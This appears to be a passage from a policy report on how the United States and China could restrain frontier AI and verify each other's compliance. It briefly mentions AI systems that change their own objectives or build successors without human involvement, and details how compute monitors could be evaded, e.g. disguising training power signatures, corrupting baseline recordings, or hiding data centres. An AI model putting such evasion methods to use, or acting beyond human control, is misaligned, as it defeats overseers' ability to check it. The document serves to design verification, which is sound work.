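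The same article proposes adjusting chip exports so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. That makes exports a more flexible tool, but it would keep China in second place permanently, which Salib says China will refuse. Adjusting exports is more likely to work if China's reward is a gap that shrinks on an agreed schedule. For example, the United States could loosen controls a little each time China renewed a limit on automated research. Washington would then have to deliberately let its lead shrink, and no American leader has said that would be acceptable.

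### Slowing down at home first

The United States would end the pause Lifland wants if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then advance only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, while also trying to slow China down. A pause would be a far more convincing signal than a month without releases, but it would use up the American lead quickly. If the lead is three months and China keeps progressing at full speed, negotiators have three months before China catches up. They might have longer if China relies heavily on copying American work.

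AI Frontiers proposes that the United States slow down at home and offer reciprocal audits, in which each country's inspectors could work inside the other's AI companies. The article argues that China would have an incentive to agree because many of the dangers, such as a rogue AI or a terrorist's new weapon, could harm both countries no matter who built the system. It also argues that inspections would expose few real secrets, since employees change jobs, publish research and can be bribed, and a company that hid from inspectors would still struggle to keep out spies.

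The argument about secrets is weaker than the one about danger. American companies are ahead, so Chinese inspectors would have more to learn than American ones. Chinese companies also have things to hide, including where some of their chips came from. The country that is behind might also fear, as Khrushchev did, that inspectors would see its weakness. According to the article, political will should appear quickly once AI becomes destabilising enough. That is possible, but neither government slowed down after the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a serious warning.

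### Longer gaps between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests a gentler method. Each company would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, then lengthen the minimum gap between releases by about two weeks after each one, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. They would use the extra time for outside safety tests. If one company cheated, the others could shorten their gaps again. Anyone can check a release date, but someone would still have to decide which models count as frontier releases.

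The method is slow to take effect. If a company starts with six weeks between releases, its next gaps would be 8, 10 and 12 weeks. It would take 30 weeks to reach the lower ceiling and 144 weeks, or almost three years, to reach the higher one. At the current speed of progress, most of the dangerous period could be over by then. Larger increments would fix this, but they would make the first steps riskier for the companies.

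It is also unclear what China would gain. The post argues that a few weeks matter less to companies already months behind, and that they would benefit more if the American companies slowed down too. The first point is fair, but if both sides delay by two weeks, the gap stays the same and Chinese companies wait longer for new American models to learn from.

The biggest weakness of release gaps is that companies could keep using unreleased models for their own research. The industry would look slower to the public, but its most capable systems would improve as fast as before, with fewer outsiders testing them. Release gaps are a reasonable first exchange, as in the April step above, but they need to lead to limits on research.

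### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest discuss a different kind of restraint. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Under this strategy the United States could develop AI as fast as it liked. The aim is to reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks before the United States gets too far ahead.

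Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI could make the United States so powerful that the penalties that deter it today would no longer matter, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. For example, a government might keep its word to avoid losing its allies' trust, then stop caring about that trust once it no longer needs allies. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and power may change the leaders who hold it, so Beijing would have to worry about the next president even if it trusted the current one.

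Public promises alone are therefore weak. Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible. Other options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems and how. Some of their ideas rely on technology that does not exist yet. They accept that it would be difficult to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would become dominant. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival doubts that AI can bring such dominance or that the United States would abuse it, because a modest promise might then be enough to prevent a war.

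A promise to use AI dominance kindly would not slow AI down, so it cannot replace the other steps. It could make them easier to accept, because second place is less frightening if the leader cannot use its position to destroy the other country. But the United States would have to offer the promise alongside real limits, because Beijing would otherwise take it as a sign that the United States plans to dominate.

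### A limit both sides might want

In Hong Kong, Gao made an exception and said he would restrict AI systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors without human involvement. The descriptions differ, but a system that redesigns itself without supervision would probably fit both. Under a limit on such systems, China could keep catching up by ordinary means, and the United States could keep its lead in everything else.

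Each side would also have a selfish reason to keep to the limit, since neither wants to lose control of its own AI. That makes the choice more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, provided leaders believe the danger is real. The limit would still be hard to apply. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that even the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set.

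## How would each side detect cheating?

Rivals can check some kinds of restraint from outside, such as delayed releases or a halt to construction. A satellite image can show that China has stopped building a data centre, but not that a new model is no longer being trained in a finished one. To check limits on training or automated research, rivals would need an inside source or the other side's cooperation.

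### What a rival can see without permission

Governments and private researchers already watch AI development in several ways. The timings below are rough judgements.

| What a rival watches | What it reveals | How soon | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | New sites, their approximate size and whether they are running | Often a year or more before a site opens | What the chips are doing |
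| Electricity use | Large, steady loads | Days or weeks, with access to grid records | Whether the load is AI |
| Chip production and trade | Roughly how many chips each country has | Months after a sale | Where smuggled chips went |
| Releases and test scores | What a public model can do | On release, perhaps months after training | Unreleased models |
| Hiring | Experts joining a project or dropping out of public view | Weeks or months | Research done by AI |
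| Whistleblowers and spies | Potentially anything, including intentions | Anywhere from days to many years | That no secret project exists |

Satellite images are the best public source. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group combines them with building permits and company statements. Its analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the computers' power use and the likely number of chips. About 80% of the time, the power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. On 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

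Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much outsiders can learn about a site in China. Workers began clearing land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts could tell because the fans on its cooling towers had left coloured streaks in images of the site, a sign that they were turning. If the American government had been watching, it would have had twenty months' warning before the building opened. By August 2026 three buildings were operating. Epoch estimates that they use 170 megawatts and have as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site.

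Such an inventory goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Images can also expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a company in the United Arab Emirates that announced in April 2025 that it had finished the steel structure of a new data centre. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. But the study found ordinary images much better at tracking construction than activity. Heat images may help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can pick out heat sources about 3.5 metres across, which might be enough to confirm that a site had shut down completely, but would not show that a busy site had switched from one kind of work to another.

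Small sites are much harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is trying to hide it.

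A high limit on training runs is easier to police than a low one, though it also allows more dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On paper, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in a day and a half and the highest in four years.

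Electricity records could help find data centers that look ordinary from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Such a load is hard to hide from a grid operator, but a rival government would have to obtain the operator's records, and a state could generate the power off the grid. Cryptocurrency mines could also be mistaken for AI data centers, because they too draw large amounts of power day and night.

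Trade and production records give a rough ceiling on how many AI chips either side could hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would nearly equal Colossus 2, though the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place. As Huawei makes more chips inside China, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of the Chinese total.

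A secret project may be easier to detect through its staff than through its buildings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A government that moved many of the best into a secret project would probably attract attention. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find such a project. Rewards might help. An American scheme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But governments can't count on an informant coming forward in time. Pasechnik revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme 14 years after the treaty banning it took effect, and undetected cheating would make a limit on AI worthless much sooner than that.

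Test scores are another clue. If a model is much better than a company's permitted computing power can explain, the company may have broken a limit on training or research. Scher warns that high scores can only justify further questions, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it. The scores also come late, and may not come at all if the company keeps the model for its own use.

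### Why outsiders cannot see the work itself

Training a model and running a finished one for customers (inference) use the same kinds of chips. Both also use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so observers cannot tell them apart by whether the cooling fans at Horinger are running. Epoch often cannot even tell which company is using a data centre, because the rental contracts are secret.

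Improvements in training methods are even harder to detect. Scher cites research on two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them had been developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them. Outsiders have some chance of noticing these larger tests, but only late in the process.

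Automated research is probably the worst case. A model that designs experiments and writes code is doing inference, so a company could obey a ban on large training runs and still use the model to speed up its research. Even an instrument that distinguished training from inference perfectly would detect no violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being useful for regulation anyway, as models gain more of their ability from running longer and from changes made after the main training.

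### What each side could open voluntarily

A government can invite checks without signing a treaty, as the Soviet Union did in 1986 when it let American scientists place seismometers near its main test site. Verification methods for AI differ widely in how ready they are and how much they would reveal.

| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and chips | Yes | Undeclared sites | Low |
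| Embedded evaluators | Yes, where a company agrees | A rival government may not believe them | Moderate |
| Whole-lab inspections by the rival | Yes, but neither government has agreed | Secret projects elsewhere | High |
| Power meters | No, researchers have tested them only in simulations and on single chips | False alarms and disguised training | Low |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | No | Nobody has built and tested a system that both sides could trust | High, unless the data stay in a sealed machine |
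| Reports signed by secure chips | Partly | Both sides must trust the chips | Low, if the security holds |

Each side would naturally start by declaring its sites and chips. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was arguably more sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests "compute accounting", which means checking both that a company used its declared chips as it claimed and that it has no undeclared ones.

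Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, which gives it three million chip-days to account for in a 30-day month. If its records cover only 2.7 million, the missing chip-days equal 10,000 chips running all month. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to exceed the limit in two of the four draft agreements. A 10% gap in the records is therefore too large, even if most of the missing chip-days were idle time.

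*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two ways to check where the chips are. In the first, inspectors ask an owner at short notice to return particular chips, which the owner cannot do if it has passed them on. In the second, a trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometres away. The timing check is much less intrusive, but it covers only declared chips.

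### Embedded evaluators and whole-lab inspections

Evaluators inside a company can see work that satellites cannot. Other industries have long used on-site inspectors. Scher notes, for example, that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

The evaluators who started at Anthropic last autumn could check most of what the company promised in November. A new pretraining run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so it should stand out in the records of which jobs use the most computing power. To check the 14-day wait, the evaluators could compare the date a model finished training with the date researchers first used it. Payroll records would show whether the company had moved staff to safety work. With access to live records, the evaluators could notice a breach within days.

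Evaluators would have more trouble with promises that depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic's waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, and a company could argue that a particular model does not. Evaluators also need to see contracts and invoices, because a company can rent computing power elsewhere. They can only vouch for the company that admits them. If METR reported that Anthropic had kept its word, Beijing would still have to trust METR, and would learn nothing about a secret American government project.

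AI Frontiers proposes reciprocal audits, also called whole-lab inspections, which would avoid this problem of trust because each country would send its own inspectors. They could walk around the offices and data centres and question staff, and would have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing use. AI companies already log most of this for their own purposes. Inspectors could examine the largest computing jobs, check how long AI agents had worked unsupervised and see which skills a training dataset was meant to improve. AI agents could read most of the records and pass suspicious ones to a person.

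This is the only proposal that could soon provide a way to check compliance with limits on automated research, because it relies on people and records that already exist. It would also expose the most secrets. An inspector has to understand a forbidden training method to recognise it, and a good method may be short enough to remember. Spies and departing employees already leak such secrets, but daily access to the code would be more damaging than a leak that takes a spy months to obtain.

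A compromise is to have software inspect the data. Baker and colleagues describe small computers, physically secured by both sides, that would take in a company's data and output only a verdict on compliance. A yes or no reveals almost nothing, whereas even a few kilobytes of output could contain a valuable algorithm. The computers could also rerun a random sample of the company's declared work and check whether the results match. Engineers still have to deal with small rounding differences between chips, which can make an honest company's results fail this check.

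### Meters, secure chips and cryptographic checks

Researchers made quick progress in 2026 on using power meters to detect AI training. A large training run proceeds in steps of about a second. In each step, the chips calculate and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in a data centre's total power use. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

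They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing power needed for training by 93–267%. The result is encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated it at a real data centre, where other machines with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

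In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor on real hardware, though on only one chip. A probe first recorded the chip's electric current during permitted work, and the monitor then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. But if the operator corrupts the first recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording and regularly run known training to check that the monitor flags it.

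Chips also contain counters that measure things like their own power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 100 hours of these readings to teach a classifier to recognise training, without slowing the chips down. This method would cost little to introduce, but the operator controls the machines that report the readings. Another approach records the data passing in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to do this without a processor that both countries have to trust, which would remove one of the main obstacles.

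Cryptography can help prove what a company did. A secure area inside a chip can sign a statement that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers this achievable within two or three years because cloud companies already sell much of the hardware. But a signed record of one job does not show that the company did nothing else. To rule out other work, inspectors would need signed records from nearly all the company's chips and a reason to believe it had no other chips.

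Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build several independent layers of checking, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, so for now a government would have to rely mainly on people to detect cheating.

### How large a lead could a cheater gain?

Suppose both countries stop large training runs. Their researchers continue to find better methods, so each still progresses at half the normal pace. One country then secretly resumes training and returns to the normal pace. The other discovers this after six months and needs three more to get its own training going again. The cheater's gain, in months of normal progress, is

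gain = (cheater's pace − restrained pace) × (detection lag + response time)

which is (1 − 0.5) × (6 + 3), or 4.5 months. At the trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, that comes to about five points, the same as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A country that began three months behind would end up six weeks ahead.

The gain is much larger if the cheater can use its new models to automate research. The last column assumes that automation lets it work at twice the normal pace.

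| Detection lag | Gain at the normal pace | Gain at twice the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 12 months | 7.5 months | 22.5 months |

How soon cheating is detected depends on how the country cheats and who is watching. If the country needs a new data centre, satellites may reveal the construction before training starts. If it uses an existing one, an embedded evaluator might notice within days, but an outsider may have to wait for a whistleblower or for the finished model.

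A government that needs three months to respond to cheating, and can tolerate losing three months, can tolerate a three-month detection lag if the cheater works at the normal pace. If the cheater works at twice that pace, even instant detection is too slow, because the government loses 4.5 months during the response alone. Cutting the response time to one month would make a one-month detection lag tolerable against the faster cheater.

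Being ready to resume a paused activity can matter as much as catching the cheater, as the United States found when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. An AI company could keep its staff, data and code ready for a large training run. But a rival might mistake these preparations for the start of cheating, so the company would be wise to declare them in advance.

### Breakout time as a design target

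The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was based on similar reasoning. It limited Iran's uranium and enrichment machines so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, giving other governments time to notice and act.

For AI, breakout time would be the time a country needs to get from permitted activity to a dangerous model or a decisive lead. It should be longer than the time the other side needs to detect the cheating, decide what to do and respond. If detection takes three months, the decision one month and the response three months, breakout time has to exceed seven months.

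Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 H100s for three months, and a country has hidden 10,000. A run started now would take 30 months, but that apparent safety margin shrinks as better methods reduce the computing power needed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount required for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a run started a year later would take ten months, and one started after two years would take just over three. The breakout time would fall below seven months after about 16 months of restraint at the slowest rate, or about four months at the fastest.

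So a limit on computing power that gives enough warning today may not do so next year. The two sides could tighten the limit, reduce the number of chips outside inspected sites or restrict research into better methods. They could also set the limit further below the dangerous level, which would help more than it seems because AI close to that level can speed up the remaining research. Once a dangerous model exists, going back is hard. Barnett points out that a country could hardly prove it had deleted every copy, since even the leading open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

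### False alarms and who judges them

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when it watches a lot of machines. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but inspectors could not investigate every alarm. They would have to look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, which a large training run should cause.

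The meter for whole data centres is more manageable. Kimpson and colleagues set its daily false-alarm rate at 0.1%. Epoch AI tracks 96 sites, so meters at all of them would give about 35 false alarms a year. Waiting a few days would rule out most of those caused by chance, because most should disappear the next day, whereas a secret run lasting months would set off the meter repeatedly. But a harmless job whose power use resembles training would also trigger the alarm every day, so someone would have to ask the operator what the job was.

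Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. The first is to ask for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors could look more closely at the site, then demand more intrusive access than they normally have. In an extreme case, they could ask the operator to switch off the suspect cluster during the investigation. That would be expensive for an innocent company, but it would prevent a guilty one from increasing its lead while the two governments argued. In the example above, each month of argument adds a month and a half to the faster cheater's lead.

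Without a treaty, each government judges the evidence for itself and can call any answer inadequate. They could ask each other questions through the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, but neither side has promised to answer. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that favours a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The commission could try to agree on what had happened and leave the governments to decide how to respond. Its experts would also need access to the site, as Meselson's early mistake about Sverdlovsk showed.

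### Can verification be good enough?

There is a strong case that neither side could reliably detect cheating. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without many human experts. Barnett adds that states may refuse to let inspectors into military sites, so even an honest government could not prove it had no hidden chips. The technical checks are unfinished, and the most useful inspections would expose secrets that the leading side wants to keep. Anyone who demands near-certainty before accepting a limit on AI research will wait years.

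Still, verification can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating not worth the risk, as the repeated-game calculations showed. A small hidden site that gains a country two weeks may not justify the risk of discovery. The two governments can also start with steps that are easy to observe, as the nuclear powers did in 1963 when they left underground tests out of their ban. For AI, each side could delay releases, keep the weights of new models private or stop building large data centres. A rival would notice an early release or published weights within a day, and would probably notice new construction within weeks.

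This reply is convincing as a starting point, but it has the same flaw as the 1963 treaty. The restraints that matter most for safety still require someone inside the facilities to check them. Companies could keep using unreleased models for research, and China would have little reason to accept a freeze on data centres. While the easier steps hold, the two sides could test meters and exchange inspectors at a few sites before either has to rely on them for anything important.

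## How could informal AI restraint become a signed treaty?

The United States and China could both delay their next frontier releases and stop building large data centres without agreeing on what counts as a frontier release, how many chips each had at the start, or how much notice each must give before resuming. Washington and Moscow left similar questions open in 1991 and later argued over them. A treaty would settle these questions in writing, but negotiating one would take time, which informal restraint is meant to save.

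### What a treaty would add

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced one of the most detailed draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles and the older treaties they draw on.

| | Matched pledges | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Whatever each side announced | Training runs above 10^24 operations; runs above 10^22 need approval |
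| Baseline data | The rival's own estimates | Owners declare every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Inspection | Whatever the host allows | Access to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |
| Disputes | Each government judges for itself | An acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, after which a council can rule |
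| Exit | At will | 12 months' notice |

The right to inspect suspect sites is weaker than it looks, because each visit would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would start with only two members, the United States and China. A suspected country could therefore block the inspectors, much as the Soviet Union wanted to be able to in 1958. Inspectors would already be working at the declared sites, so the veto would mainly protect secret sites, which are the harder problem.

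Matched pledges between two countries also leave other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how a treaty could gain more time. Members would deny non-members advanced chips and ban imports of their AI services, while countries that joined could use shared computing clusters.

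Ratification is often the slowest part of making a treaty, and it can fail, as it did when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. But a ratified treaty is harder to abandon than an informal pledge. A president can quickly drop a predecessor's pledge, whereas leaving a ratified treaty normally requires formal notice and a public reason.

### When a public promise binds a state

A government can also bind itself legally without signing anything. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. In a note to New Zealand, France added that the summer's tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last in the atmosphere.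 On 25 July the president dropped that qualification and told a press conference that they would be the last. In October the defence minister twice ruled out atmospheric tests in 1975, and confirmed that he too had omitted the qualification.

Australia did not think this was enough, and its attorney-general told the Australian Senate that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed, and held on 20 December that France's statements, taken together, legally obliged it to stop. Since Australia had asked for that, the court declared the dispute over without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

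The court reasoned that a public promise binds a state if the state intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the promise, reply to it or give anything in return, and a spoken promise counts as much as a written one. The court based this on good faith, the same principle that obliges states to keep their treaties. It added that courts should interpret such promises narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. France continued testing underground, which its promise did not cover.

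Several lawyers thought the court had required too little to make a promise binding. Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, welcomed the ruling because nuclear powers need to be able to believe each other. But he pointed out that Australia and New Zealand had not relied on the French statements, since they had carried on with their case. If nobody has to rely on a promise for it to bind, a state might be unable to withdraw one that has affected no one. Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, counted only six of the fifteen judges behind the key reasoning, with five disagreeing and four withholding their views. France itself had argued the opposite in 1957, saying that Egypt could amend or cancel its declaration on the Suez Canal in the same way it had made it.

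The court's basis for finding that France intended to be legally bound is also unclear. None of the statements it quoted mentioned a legal duty, and France had always insisted that its tests broke no law. A government can announce a plan without meaning to give up the right to change it.

The court was more cautious in 1986, when it found that a statement by Mali's head of state during a border dispute with Burkina Faso was not a binding promise. According to Casebriefs' *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso/Mali)*, one reason was that nothing had prevented the two countries from making a formal agreement instead.

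### What this means for AI pledges

The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew ten guiding principles from the French case and others like it. A pledge creates obligations only if it is clear and specific. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make a binding pledge by virtue of their office, while other officials need authority in the field concerned. A state cannot revoke a binding pledge arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms for revocation in the pledge, how far others have relied on the pledge, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

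By these standards, neither government has bound itself to limit frontier AI. The official statements from Shenzhen were too vague. Scott Bessent's account was more specific, but a treasury secretary does not automatically have the power to bind the United States on military AI. A president who publicly promised that no American company would train a model above a stated size before 2028 would come much closer. Even then, the United States could cite the 1986 case and argue that it would have signed an agreement with China if it had wanted to be bound.

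Enforcement would be harder still. Neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so neither could normally take the other there. Franck's example shows that even a legally binding promise may not be kept. He argued that President Nixon had bound the United States by promising South Vietnam that it would "react vigorously" to a new northern offensive, whatever Congress did afterwards. The United States did not intervene when South Vietnam fell in April 1975.

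The law could discourage useful pledges. A United Nations report on unilateral acts records the objection that governments want to make statements without worrying that they are binding themselves legally. A pledge is easiest for a rival to match when it gives a number and a date, but those details also make the pledge more likely to be legally binding. A government can avoid being bound by saying that its pledge is political, as Russia said of its 1991–92 promises. It can also state that the pledge lapses if the other side does not follow.

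Company pledges are different because the principles cover only states. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, creates no international obligation. National law might help a customer or investor who lost money because a company lied, but that is very different from a court ordering the company to keep waiting. Before the United States could offer China a company's practice, it would have to require that practice by law or otherwise take responsibility for it.

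### Turning practice into an agreement

A unilateral act has led to a treaty before. In 1945 President Truman claimed American rights over the continental shelf, the shallow seabed off the country's coasts. Other states made similar claims, and in 1958 a convention in Geneva adopted the main principle. The International Law Commission describes this as a very short time for a new rule of international law. But Truman's example was easy to follow because each state that copied it gained rights to seabed. Restraint on AI requires states to give something up, so the practice needs more support to last.

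A government can set an end date for its pledge and renew the pledge if the other side has matched it. Eisenhower's 1958 offer to suspend nuclear tests worked roughly like this. Short terms make a pledge less risky and give negotiators a deadline. They also give opponents at home a regular chance to end it, and if a breakdown in talks ends the restraint too, one stubborn negotiator can make both sides lose everything they have gained.

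Technical talks during the pause can give negotiators evidence they would otherwise lack, as the 1958 talks did. American and Chinese engineers could run known computing jobs at a declared data centre and check whether each side's instruments recognised the training runs. Negotiators would learn from the results how low a limit they could police.

Domestic law can make restraint outlast the leader who announced it. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), the United States passed its 1992 nuclear test moratorium law after campaigners used the Soviet pause in testing to press members of both parties for a matching one. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes strengthening national AI laws in steps. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. An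 international agency would check that national rules were working, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

Two governments with similar laws would already have some of the definitions and records a treaty needs. But Belfield expects the process to take years or decades, which looks slow given AI progress in 2026. Access to foreign chips also becomes a weaker reward for China as it produces more of its own.

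Exchanging data prepares governments for a treaty more directly. MIRI's draft treaty would put sites with more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. No government could meet that schedule unless it had been counting chips long before it signed.

### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues also describe how the United States and China might reach their treaty. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

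1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Each year, the governments confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres, and they notify each other before major training runs.
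3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it, with the safeguards still in place.

The early stages build trust mostly through sharing information. The first two would restrict some uses of AI but would not slow its development. The sequence has no dates, and if those two stages took even two years, the treaty might come too late to do what its supporters want. Reciprocal restraint could slow development in the meantime. For example, when one government notified the other of a major training run, it could also offer to postpone the run for a month if the other postponed one of its own.

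By December 2026 the United States and China had made general statements on human control and had a channel for reporting AI incidents, which covered parts of the first two stages. They had not announced any regular exchange of data about their systems or data centres.

### Could informal restraint get in the way?

Governments may find some informal restraint comfortable enough that they stop trying for a treaty. Nuclear testing offers some evidence of this, since tests have almost stopped but the test ban treaty is still not in force (Pifer, 2024, *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). A working moratorium lets a politician oppose both tests and a binding ban. In a 2016 hearing, a senator said that not testing was fine as a policy, but objected that the administration might make it binding through the United Nations (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 114-724*).

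This does not prove that the moratorium blocked the treaty. The senator might have opposed ratification anyway, and without the moratorium there might have been more tests. Koplow (2015), in *Nuclear Arms Control by a Pen and a Phone*, accepts that measures a president can take alone are "inferior" to a Senate vote, but recommends considering them seriously when ratification has no chance. This is a good argument for informal restraint on AI too, because the United States and China are not negotiating a treaty that it could displace.

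The worry is more convincing when an informal exchange leaves one side with too little to trade, as happened to the United States with tactical nuclear weapons after 1991, or gives it most of what it wanted. If Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights in return for a short delay in American releases, Washington might lose interest in talks that could restrict American research. Each side would therefore be wise to keep its most valuable concessions temporary until the other agreed to negotiate on what the first side still wanted.

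Informal AI restraint may also keep up the pressure for a treaty because it is a poor substitute for one. A cap on training compute weakens as methods improve, unlike a ban on nuclear explosions, which means the same thing after thirty years. Governments would have to keep renegotiating the cap or watch it become meaningless. But the public might not notice the cap weakening if companies were still delaying their releases.

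### What happens when the pause ends

A pause on large training runs does not stop companies from buying chips or improving their methods. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, the first training run after a two-year pause could be effectively 81 times as large as the last one before it. Without a pause, developers would probably have made that gain over several models and could have learned from each. The real jump might be smaller, since companies that cannot train large models have less reason to buy chips and fewer chances to test ideas, but it could still be dangerous.

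The two sides could reduce the jump by limiting chips or research as well. If the number of chips stayed the same, only the threefold yearly gain from better methods would remain, and the jump would be ninefold instead of 81-fold. They could also lift the cap gradually. Tripling it every three months would spread an 81-fold increase over a year and leave time to test the models at each step.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed comparable treaties and found that none stated particular criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly covered what happens if one member wants to leave. Such criteria matter for AI because governments can agree on a limit for different reasons. If one worries about losing control of AI and another about unemployment, they will disagree about when it is safe to continue.

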